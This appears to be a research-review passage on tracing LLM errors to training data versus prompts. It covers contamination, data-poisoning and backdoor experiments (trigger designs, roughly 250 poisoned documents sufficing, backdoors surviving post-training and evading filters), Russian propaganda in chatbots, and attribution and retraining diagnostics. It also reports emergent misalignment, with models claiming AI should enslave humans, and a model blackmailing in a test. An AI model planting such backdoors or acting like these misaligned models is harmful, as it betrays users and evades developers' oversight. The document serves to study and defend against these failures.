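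A model can't answer a question written after its training corpus ended by recalling a copy of it. But new questions of the same kind would not have exposed the contamination in the MuSR experiment, because the models improved equally on the half without duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each benchmark alongside a related test from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. If only the benchmark score rises, the model may have learned little beyond that kind of question.

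## Poisoned and harmful training examples

People add poisoned examples to a training corpus to change how the model behaves, whereas duplicates and outdated pages usually get in by accident. Some poisoned examples change the model's answers to any question on a subject. Others create a backdoor, so that the model behaves as if its corpus were clean unless the prompt contains a certain trigger.

### Poison without a trigger

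In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included some planted questions and answers. The planted text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The team then compared the probability each model assigned to new statements favouring that company with the probability it assigned to the same statements with the names swapped.

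When planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the statement for the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. Ordinary post-training removed most of this difference, leaving 54.0% against 51.3%. The test had only 20 new statements for each of three pairs of companies, so the remaining gap could be due to chance. In the smallest model, about 40% of the effect remained after post-training.

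In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile by replacing some of its text with medical misinformation. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to repeat medical errors. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing that share with vaccine misinformation, or one million of 100 billion tokens, increased harmful content by 4.8%.

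The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. The researchers detected the harm by reading hundreds of passages that the models generated from short openings, such as a drug's name followed by "risks". The benchmarks consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions from across medicine. MedQA, for example, has 1,273 English test questions. If a dozen concerned a poisoned topic and the poison turned four right answers into wrong ones, the score would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. Another benchmark, PubMedQA, includes a research abstract with each question, so a model can answer from the prompt even if it has learned something false.

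### A backdoor in the two-by-two comparison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. For some models, 0.1% of the text was planted; for the others, none was. They then gave every model the same clean post-training, which turned it into an agent that issues commands on a user's computer. The planted text was meant to make the agent run a harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. One trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path.

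These are the rates at which the 4-billion-parameter models issued the harmful command:

| | Requests without the trigger | Requests with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean corpus | 0% | 0% |
| Poisoned corpus | 0.0% | 92.7% |

The 92.7% is the share of requests on which the model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, while the 0.0% beside it is the share of single attempts in which it did. This difference in units doesn't change the pattern, which is that planted text alone has almost no effect, the trigger alone has none, and nearly the whole effect requires both.

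Someone who had only the poisoned model would see only the bottom row, where the model works on almost every request and fails on one unusual kind. A runtime mismatch would produce the same pattern. The top row rules out a mismatch, because a clean model never issues the command on the same requests. Only the poisoned model was trained on the trigger, so these requests are closer to its training data than to the clean model's.

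The backdoor also worked on file paths that were not in the planted text, so the model had learned a general pattern rather than a list of paths. The rate was only 10.5% with the other trigger, a rare string of characters inside a longer request.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger, the rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. The rate was low right after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests, but it reached 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and hardly changed after that. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

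Graf and colleagues found the opposite, that the preferences they planted faded most in the larger models. Perhaps ordinary post-training conversations affect a model's general preferences but almost never include a trigger, so they don't counteract a backdoor. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this explanation.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the success of a poisoning attack depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the corpus. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage. That would make large models relatively safe, because even 0.1% of a corpus of trillions of tokens is billions of tokens.

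"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The other half, which came only from the two smallest sizes, trained on half or double that amount. Each training corpus included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. At 20 tokens per parameter, those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

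Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A likely reason for the pretraining result is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution of the poison in a larger corpus.

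The number 250 is not a general threshold. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the pretrained models in the study did not go through realistic post-training. In a single run by Hu and colleagues, about 2,500 planted documents, ten times as many, led the finished 4-billion-parameter agent to issue the harmful command on only 1.4% of requests containing the rare string. The 92.7% rate required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus, roughly 500,000 documents.

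There is also nothing else in the corpus to indicate what should follow a trigger phrase, so a few hundred examples can determine the model's response to it. By contrast, examples of a false claim about a war or a vaccine have to outweigh everything else the corpus contains on the subject.

### Did Russian websites poison chatbots?

Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers agree that chatbots sometimes repeat its claims but disagree about why.

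The best-known accusation comes from Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The audit concluded that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots rather than human readers. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. But the accusation covers both search results and web crawlers, so it doesn't separate what a model learned in training from what it found at runtime.

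Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025). They repeatedly asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning that the claim was unverified.

Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers therefore attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns mostly unreliable ones.

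The 33% and 5% figures don't directly contradict each other, because only five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and three others concerned claims that major outlets had already debunked. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions and counted some answers that had identified the claim as disinformation.

Citations of Pravda concentrated in narrow questions fit both explanations, because planted training text should have the most influence on subjects about which the corpus contains little else. This weakens their own argument too, which assumes that planted text would lead to citations across all kinds of questions. A citation shows that the chatbot found a page by searching, but the model may also have learned from similar pages in training.

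DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, provides better evidence for the search explanation in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), although it argues that propaganda has already compromised training data. It found only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024, a few months before both audits. The chatbots in those audits therefore probably learned little from that site through Common Crawl, though developers also run their own crawlers and the network has many other sites.

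By November 2025 the number of Pravda pages in Common Crawl had risen to about 40,000, so newer models could be different. This number isn't comparable to the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, because Pravda's claims have to compete with other text in the training data and a trigger phrase doesn't. Developers' filters may also remove some of the pages before training.

DFRLab tested for this by giving Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checking whether the model reproduced the rest. The model completed a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. The article, which made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine, had at least 17 copies in Common Crawl that year. The model did not reproduce text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. The test provided little evidence about Pravda itself, since most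 of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. A model that can complete a propaganda article may also still reject its claims when a user asks about them.

### Planted pages and search

Even if the search explanation is right, someone may have planted the propaganda deliberately. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company, describe plans for Wikipedia-style sites that would influence search engines and chatbots, according to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). Such propaganda can reach the model through the prompt, as a genuine but outdated document does, without entering the training corpus.

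GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) shows the problem has persisted in newer models. GDI, which studies online disinformation, asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about contested or false claims that Russian-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. Claude repeated the claims in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71% of its 128. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. GDI chose these questions because reliable coverage was missing, so ordinary users should see far lower rates.

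One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media reports from July 2026 and said it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as fact. Claude is much more likely to have got the claim from search than from training, because the claim was so recent and Claude described the reports it had found.

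### What would settle the dispute

The simplest way to test whether a model's false claims come from search results or training data is to ask it the same questions with search turned off. Claims that disappear probably came from search results. Those that remain may have come from training data, if they were circulating before the model's training ended.

Even then, the model may be guessing or agreeing with the question. Testers could check by inventing equally obscure claims that nobody has published. If the model endorses those just as often, it isn't repeating Pravda. The strongest evidence would come from training two models that differ only in whether their corpus includes Pravda pages.

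In a related test on Claude, GDI left search on but blocked 191 sites. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers before the block and for one after it. But about as many answers agreed with the claims as before (10 and 13 of the 34 in the two conditions). Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the questions may have suggested the answers, but the sample is too small to tell.

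### Harm far from the bad examples

A planted claim about Ukraine affects answers about Ukraine, so an investigator knows which part of the corpus to search. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) describe a case in which searching by topic would fail. They fine-tuned models on examples of an assistant that answers programming requests with insecure code and doesn't warn the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by giving dangerous advice or claiming that AI should enslave humans.

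When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, this wider misbehaviour did not appear, so the code alone wasn't the cause. It seems to matter that the examples showed an assistant harming a user who trusted it. In another version of the examples, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the wider misbehaviour was largely confined to prompts with that trigger.

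Suppose a model fine-tuned on insecure code gives a patient dangerous medical advice. A developer who searched the fine-tuning data for bad medical advice would find none, and might conclude that the patient's question was too unfamiliar to the model. Retraining the model without the insecure code would show that the code was the cause.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that harmful fine-tuning causes broad misbehaviour, which varies considerably from one question to another. The original model's internal activity on a question helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. The fine-tuning also changed internal activity in similar ways on training prompts and unrelated test questions. These results suggest that the harmful examples change something general in the model, and that the original model influences which questions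 reveal the change. Testers may be able to use the original model's activity to choose the questions most likely to expose a problem.

### Checking sources and filtering text

Developers can keep out some poisoned text by checking its source. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, excludes the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. This takes little effort and needs no judgement about individual claims, but it works only for sources that someone has already identified.

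Poisoned text on otherwise respectable pages is harder to catch. Most filters score whole pages, so a false comment under a good article barely changes the page's score. Graf and colleagues simulated planting text in the public comments of web pages and estimated that about one attempt in 750 would reach the final corpus of an open data pipeline. They suggest handling comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to spot additions.

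Filters also have to catch nearly every planted document. If someone plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The planted text in the strongest attack by Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical writing and contained no unusual strings, so a filter that looks for anomalies would have little to detect.

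### Retraining and checking the model's output

Further training on clean text may weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor that switched a model's language faded slowly under continued clean pretraining, and that the speed depended on how they had introduced the poison. But the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents remained after three stages of clean post-training. The planted company preferences faded enough after ordinary post-training that DFRLab's claim that a full retrain is the only fix for poisoned training data is too strong as a general rule. For a backdoor, though, the most dependable repair is retraining without the planted text, which requires finding that text first.

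Developers can also check a model's output before it causes harm. Alber and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract medical claims from a model's answers and compared them with a database of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts. The method caught 91.9% of harmful passages. The other score they report implies that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. Such a check may also reject a true discovery that isn't yet in the database.

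For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what a program can do and requiring a person to approve risky commands. These measures don't require knowing the trigger, because a harmful command can be blocked after the model writes it and before it runs. They don't repair the model, and they offer less protection against harmful answers than against harmful actions.

### Why ordinary tests don't clear a model

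The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one scored 58.3%. A larger test of the same kind would not help much. If a trigger occurs in a fraction q of ordinary prompts, the chance that a test with n such prompts includes it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs once in a million prompts, a test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. A 95% chance would take about 3 million prompts, and even then the model might not show the planted behaviour when the trigger appeared.

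Guessing the trigger may not work either. When Souly and colleagues tested the language-switching backdoor with phrases that resembled its trigger, the models behaved normally. An ordinary trigger can be just as easy to miss, because it may be common on the attacker's target computers but absent from everyone else's tests. Methods for tracing a bad answer to its training text can help once someone has seen the answer, but the first person to see a backdoor's output may be the victim.

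## Tests that tell the two apart

Automatic error labeling doesn't establish whether the training data or the prompt caused an error. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers*, trained a model to sort errors into 15 categories, including "hallucination" and "process error", which describe what is wrong with an answer but not what caused it.

To find the cause, a tester has to change something and see whether the error goes away. The easiest tests change only the prompt, so any user can run them. The others require access to the model's internals, its training corpus, or enough computing power to retrain the model.

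### Asking again in other words

In a re-elicitation test, the tester takes a question that the model got wrong and asks it again in different wordings, without adding hints. The tester can also vary the instructions and the randomness of token sampling. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. If any attempt gives the right answer, the error is a semantic illusion. If no attempt is right but the model admits at least once that it is unsure, the outcome is expressed uncertainty. If every attempt gives a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation.

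The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other factual questions, using up to 30 paraphrases of each. Ten paraphrases gave much the same labels as 30, with agreement of about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. Adding an instruction that allowed "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. Without such an instruction, many guesses will look like firm false beliefs, so testers should include one.

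The labels helped predict which errors existing methods could correct. Methods that look for signs of uncertainty, such as inconsistent answers, corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9% of the confabulations. These methods used only the original question, so the paraphrases couldn't have helped them. But the experiment covered two fairly small models and only factual questions, so the results may not apply to larger models or to tasks such as programming.

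When a model confabulates, the relevant training text may be absent, false or too rare for the model to have learned it well, so the test narrows down the cause without identifying it.

A semantic illusion shows that the model can produce the right answer, but it doesn't rule out a defect in the training data. A corpus with many outdated pages and a few current ones can produce the same result. For example, adding a date to a question may lead the model to name a more recent office-holder. A backdoor can too, because a paraphrase that happens to drop the trigger restores normal behaviour.

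The label can also be wrong for a single question if the tester tries too few paraphrases. For a typical semantic illusion on Llama 3.1 8B, only 13% of paraphrases produced the right answer. If each paraphrase independently has a 13% chance of success, ten will all fail about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25), and the tester will wrongly record a confabulation. With thirty paraphrases, this happens less than 2% of the time.

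The opposite mistake is likely when a question has few possible answers. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will almost certainly be right at least once in ten attempts, so the tester should count the right answers instead of looking for just one.

Calderon and colleagues found that natural rewording made no significant difference on average. This need not conflict with these results, because answers to individual questions can change while average accuracy stays the same, and a re-elicitation test needs only one success. Their own test, which supplies the original passage, is a stronger check for stored facts. GPT-5 recalled stored facts less often when they reversed the order of the original text in the question (74% against 83%), but reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. A model can therefore recognise an answer that it fails to produce. The full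 set of tests costs about $500 for a frontier model.

Researchers often skip the easy test of whether rewording removes an error. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of those had never run this test. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first author on a hallucination paper. Nineteen thought it important to distinguish a missing fact from a misapplied one, and 18 to distinguish errors that come from the training data from those that arise at runtime. Twenty-three thought researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The survey is small and measures researchers' opinions, not the causes of errors.

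### Supplying the fact

Another test is to put the missing fact in the prompt. Suppose a pump needs servicing every 12 months and was last serviced in March 2026. A customer asks the pump maker's support assistant when the next service is due, and it answers March 2028. The customer then adds the correct interval to the prompt and asks again. If the assistant now answers March 2027, it can do the calculation, and the problem was the interval. If it is still wrong, the problem is the calculation or the way the model uses its prompt, and correcting the interval in the corpus may not help.

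A right answer at this point doesn't show whether the model never learned the interval, learned a false one, or failed to recall the correct one. The model may also follow whatever number the prompt contains. Supplying a wrong interval, such as 18 months, tests for this. An answer of September 2027 would show that the model is relying on the prompt, so its earlier success reveals little about what it learned in training.

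The automatic methods of supplying knowledge that Kim and colleagues tested corrected only about 20% of confabulations, possibly because the added text often lacked the fact the model needed. A tester should therefore write the fact into the prompt by hand instead of relying on a search to find it.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a prompt is

Someone with the model's weights can measure how unusual a prompt looks inside the model. Suresh and colleagues, who counted active features in a sparse autoencoder, also combined two signs of unfamiliarity in an "energy score":

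F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here x is the model's internal activity at one layer, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The first part is the reconstruction error divided by s, its median on the autoencoder's training text. In the second part, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature is active. A feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of log 99, or about 4.6, while one active on half of them has a weight of zero. The score is high when the activity is hard to reconstruct or when rare features are active.

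For a small model trained only on cleanly spelled stories, the average score was 527.9 on clean text and 568.7 when half the words had typos. With typos in only 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so the score is better for comparing batches of prompts than for judging a single prompt.

Two testers who use different measures of unfamiliarity could easily disagree about whether a prompt is unfamiliar. Suresh and colleagues compared their energy score with entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and with Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the model's internal activity is from its usual range. The correlations were below 0.09. Fine-tuning on the texts with the highest energy scores worked better than using texts chosen by the other measures, so the energy score does capture something useful.

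The score also depends on the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B was trained on chatbot conversations, so a legal contract could score high even if Llama's pretraining data included many contracts.

Even a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a prompt is would not show that the unfamiliarity caused the error. Suresh and colleagues adjusted Llama 3.1 8B so that its internal activity on error-filled speech transcripts became more like its activity on clean text. Its score on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but its score on clean text also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so the gap shrank by only about one percentage point. The model seems mainly to have become better at the task. A more direct test is to correct the transcript and see whether the answer changes.

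### Splitting a fall in performance

If a model does worse in use than in testing, the users may be asking different questions, or the right answers may have changed. A developer with questions and correct answers from both settings can estimate how much each contributes. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the rise in average loss as follows:

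E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

P is the distribution of inputs in training, and Q is the distribution in use. R_P and R_Q are the average losses on a given input, judged by the right answers in training and in use, respectively. S is a shared distribution that gives most weight to inputs common in both settings. We need S because we can't check whether the answer to a question has changed if the question occurs in only one setting. The two differences in brackets measure the effect of changed inputs, and E_S[R_Q − R_P] measures that of changed answers.

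To estimate S, the developer trains a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The developer then weights each training input by the classifier's estimated probability that it came from use, and each input from use by the estimated probability that it came from training. Inputs that the classifier can't confidently assign to either set therefore count the most.

Suppose 80% of the pump assistant's test questions were about parts and 20% about servicing, but in use the proportions are reversed. The company has also changed its service intervals, so the error rate on servicing questions has risen from 20% to 40%, while the rate on parts questions is still 5%. The overall error rate therefore rises from 8% to 33%. The shared distribution is half parts and half servicing, with an error rate of 12.5% under the old answers and 22.5% under the new ones. Of the 25-point rise, the formula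 attributes 15 points (4.5 + 10.5) to the change in the mix of questions and 10 to the changed answers.

This split is partly a convention. The error rate would have risen by 9 points if only the mix of questions had changed, and by 4 if only the answers had changed. The other 12 points occur only because both changed. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary to measure part of the input shift under the old answers and part under the new ones.

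Researchers tested the method on software that uses census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew the correct diagnosis.

| Shift | Main cause found | Repair | Accuracy after shift | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out | Changed answers | Add education | 61% | 70% |
| From people aged 25 or under to everyone | New kinds of input | Collect data on all ages | 66% | 73% |
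| From a sample with too many young people to everyone | Changed mix of inputs | Reweight existing data | 69% | 80% |

The repairs worked, which supports the diagnoses. A stricter check would also try the repairs that each diagnosis rules out.

The method has been tested on tables and images but not on language models, and its results depend on how software represents the inputs. Cai and colleagues applied it to a satellite image classifier, and it attributed most of the drop in accuracy to changed inputs. A second classifier, trained to represent old and new images similarly, did no better on new images, but the method attributed most of its drop to changed answers. The same problem arises with prompts, because a developer has to choose a numerical representation of each prompt before comparing them.

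Namkoong's slides, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, report that changed answers were the main cause in 80% of 169 cases where performance on tabular data fell substantially. Nobody knows whether the share is similar for chatbots. An average can also hide a large fall in performance for one group of users, so Singh, Xia and colleagues look for badly affected subgroups before trying to explain the shift (*Who experiences large model decay and why?*).

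### Searching the corpus

A developer who has the training corpus can search it for the text behind an error. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this for models whose training data the institute has published. It finds the longest runs of words in an answer that occur verbatim in the corpus, using the same kind of sorted index as deduplication software (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). It keeps the runs with the least common combinations of words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many keywords they share with the prompt and answer. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

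In one case the tool exposed a probable data defect. A 13-billion-parameter Ai2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) reports that a search found the August date in post-training examples, and that the team removed text about cutoff dates from the data for a larger model. Someone without access to the corpus could easily have mistaken the answer for a random guess.

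Liu and colleagues warn that a match between a model's answer and a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. GeekWire describes two explanations of how a model adds 36 and 59. Anthropic traced the answer to calculations inside its model, while Ai2 found the sum and its answer several times in its own training data. Both may be right, since they concern different models, and a model can calculate a sum it has seen before. Testing a model on sums that don't occur in its training data would show whether it depends on copies.

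Searching the corpus can produce false matches. OLMoTrace merges overlapping runs of words, and *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that the merged passage may not appear in full anywhere in the corpus.

Exact search, the method OLMoTrace uses, can also miss the real source. When programmers rename the variables in code, it finds only short fragments that many files share. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that for passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a fingerprint-based method on mean reciprocal rank. This measure is 100% if the true source always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

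A match may also fall outside the part of the answer that is wrong. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter Ai2 model and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in its intermediate reasoning and about 1% were in the decision. A low share is expected because decisions are short, but a developer should still check that a match covers the claim in question.

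Outsiders can't search a closed corpus, and contamination detectors are an unreliable substitute.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

Search can find only text that resembles the answer. Data attribution is meant to find the training text that made the answer more likely, even if it is worded differently. Most methods use gradients, which show how a model's weights must change to make a given text more probable. If a training example and a wrong answer have similar gradients, training on that example probably made the answer more likely.

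Li and colleagues planted false, harmful and backdoor examples in fine-tuning data, then looked for them using the model's internal activity instead of its weights. For each training example, their method records the activity at the end of the prompt and the change in activity that would make the start of the answer more probable. It then ranks the examples by how closely both records match those for the bad answer. The table shows the share of the highest-ranked examples that were planted, for Llama 3 8B. LESS and influence functions, the classic method, are earlier methods that use gradients of the weights.

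| Method | Harmful, top 10 | Harmful, top 250 | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal activity | 100% | 99% | 100% | 99.9% |
| LESS | 96% | 24% | 6% | 5% |
| Influence functions | 2% | 23% | 1% | 4% |

LESS would be good enough for finding a few harmful examples but useless for finding this backdoor. The new method's results are impressive, but the six methods it was compared with all used gradients. Harmful requests and prompts with a trigger differ visibly from ordinary instructions, so a simple text comparison might also have found many of them.

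*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. *DATE-LM* (2025) says keyword search did well in earlier tests because the questions and training examples shared wording. Its own test broke that overlap by consistently corrupting the answers. Keyword search then ranked only 24% to 31% of the relevant examples in its top 50, and attribution methods did better.

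Computation is becoming less of an obstacle. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a way to compress gradients that works for models with 70 billion parameters. But *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that one type of influence score changes with the order in which a model reads its training documents, and that checks within a single run may not reveal this variation. A developer should therefore repeat the calculation with several random orders before blaming a document.

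### Retraining the model

Search and attribution identify training text that may have caused an error. Controlled retraining, with and without that text, can show whether it did. A developer may be able to afford this for a small fine-tuning run, but rarely for the pretraining of a large model.

Ai2 describes an experiment that needs less compute, in which researchers added new facts to Olmo models' training data partway through pretraining and left the rest of each batch unchanged. A model's confidence in a fact jumped as soon as the fact appeared, then faded as training continued. It faded more slowly if the model was trained on paraphrases instead of exact repeats. A developer could test suspect text the same way. But testing immediately after adding the text would exaggerate its lasting effect, and a positive result would show only that the text can cause the error, not that it caused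 the original one.

Retraining without the suspect text is a better test of the original error, but it needs a control. The developer should also train a model with the same amount of unrelated text removed, and repeat each run with different random seeds.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the pump maker fine-tuned an open model on its own documents. A technician types "H40 svc int?", meaning the service interval of the H40 pump, and the assistant replies "24 months". That was correct until January 2026, when the company changed it to 12. The fine-tuning data may contain the old manual, contain no manual at all, or contain the new manual but nothing like the technician's shorthand. Each possibility predicts a different pattern of results:

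| Test | Old manual | No manual | New manual, unfamiliar shorthand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in full sentences | "24 months" | Guesses | "12 months" |
| Put the new manual in the prompt | "12 months" | "12 months" | "12 months" |
| Measure unfamiliarity | High or low | High or low | High |
| Search the fine-tuning data | Old manual | Nothing relevant | New manual |
| Retrain without the old manual | Fewer "24 months" | No change | No change |

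The company asks 30 versions of the question in full sentences. The assistant answers "24 months" 29 times and "18 months" once, so the shorthand can't be the whole problem. The repeated answer suggests the model learned it from outdated text, but 24 months is a common interval, so a model that had never seen a manual might also guess it every time.

With the new manual in the prompt, the assistant answers "12 months". All three explanations predict this, so the result shows only that the model can read and use the manual.

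The shorthand gets a high unfamiliarity score. A developer who ran this test first might have blamed the shorthand and stopped investigating, even though full sentences produce the same wrong answer.

A search for "H40" and "24 months" finds 12 copies of the old manual and no copy of the new one. It misses two sample conversations in which a support agent tells a customer to service the pump "every two years". Data attribution ranks those conversations above the manual. The company then retrains the assistant on different versions of the data, with three runs for each, and asks the 30 questions again. These are the invented averages:

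| Fine-tuning data | "24 months" | "12 months" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29 | 0 | 1 |
| 14 unrelated documents removed | 28 | 0 | 2 |
| Old manual removed | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| Old manual and conversations removed | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| Manual and conversations updated | 0 | 29 | 1 |

If the company had removed only the manual, it might have concluded that outdated text was a minor cause. Removing the conversations as well almost eliminates "24 months", so the outdated text explains why the assistant kept giving that answer. Most answers are still wrong because nothing in the data gives the new interval. If the assistant had kept saying "24 months" after every removal, the next place to look would have been the original model's pretraining corpus, which the company may not be able to search.

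Finally, the company tests the updated assistant on 30 questions in shorthand. It gets 21 right, compared with 29 in full sentences. The shorthand did cause errors, but nobody could measure its effect while the assistant got every version of the question wrong.

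## Choosing the repair

Updating the manual corrected the pump assistant's service interval, but no change to the manual would have fixed its trouble with shorthand. A repair that doesn't fit the fault wastes effort and can add new errors. This table gives a starting point for choosing a repair.

| Fault | Repair to try first | Repair likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| The corpus repeats a false claim | Correct the corpus and retrain | Rephrase the question |
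| The fact changed after training | Retrieve a current document | Rephrase the question |
| The model learned the fact but doesn't recall it | Rephrase, or allow reasoning steps | Add more pages about it |
| The task is unlike the training data | Add worked examples to the prompt, or fine-tune on the task | Remove errors from the corpus |
| Neither the model nor any source has the answer | Abstain | Fine-tune the model to answer anyway |

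Even a repair from the middle column can fail. Rephrasing a prompt helps only if some wording gets the right answer. A retrieved document may itself be outdated, and removing duplicates can delete the newest copies of a page. Abstaining prevents wrong answers whatever their cause, but it also blocks right ones, as happened when models withheld answers they couldn't repeat.

### Deleting bad examples

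Deleting the training examples that cause a fault may not repair it. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that OLMo 3 7B had picked up in fine-tuning, such as heavy use of bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several attribution methods to look for the examples responsible, then retrained the model without them. Most of the habits hardly changed. The exception was the model's tendency to refuse requests.

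Attribution had worked far better on planted harmful and backdoor examples, which differ visibly from the rest of the training data, whereas a habit such as using bold type may be spread thinly over thousands of ordinary answers.

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, called the teacher. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that two unwanted traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the prompts and their answers left both traits in place, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts removed both.

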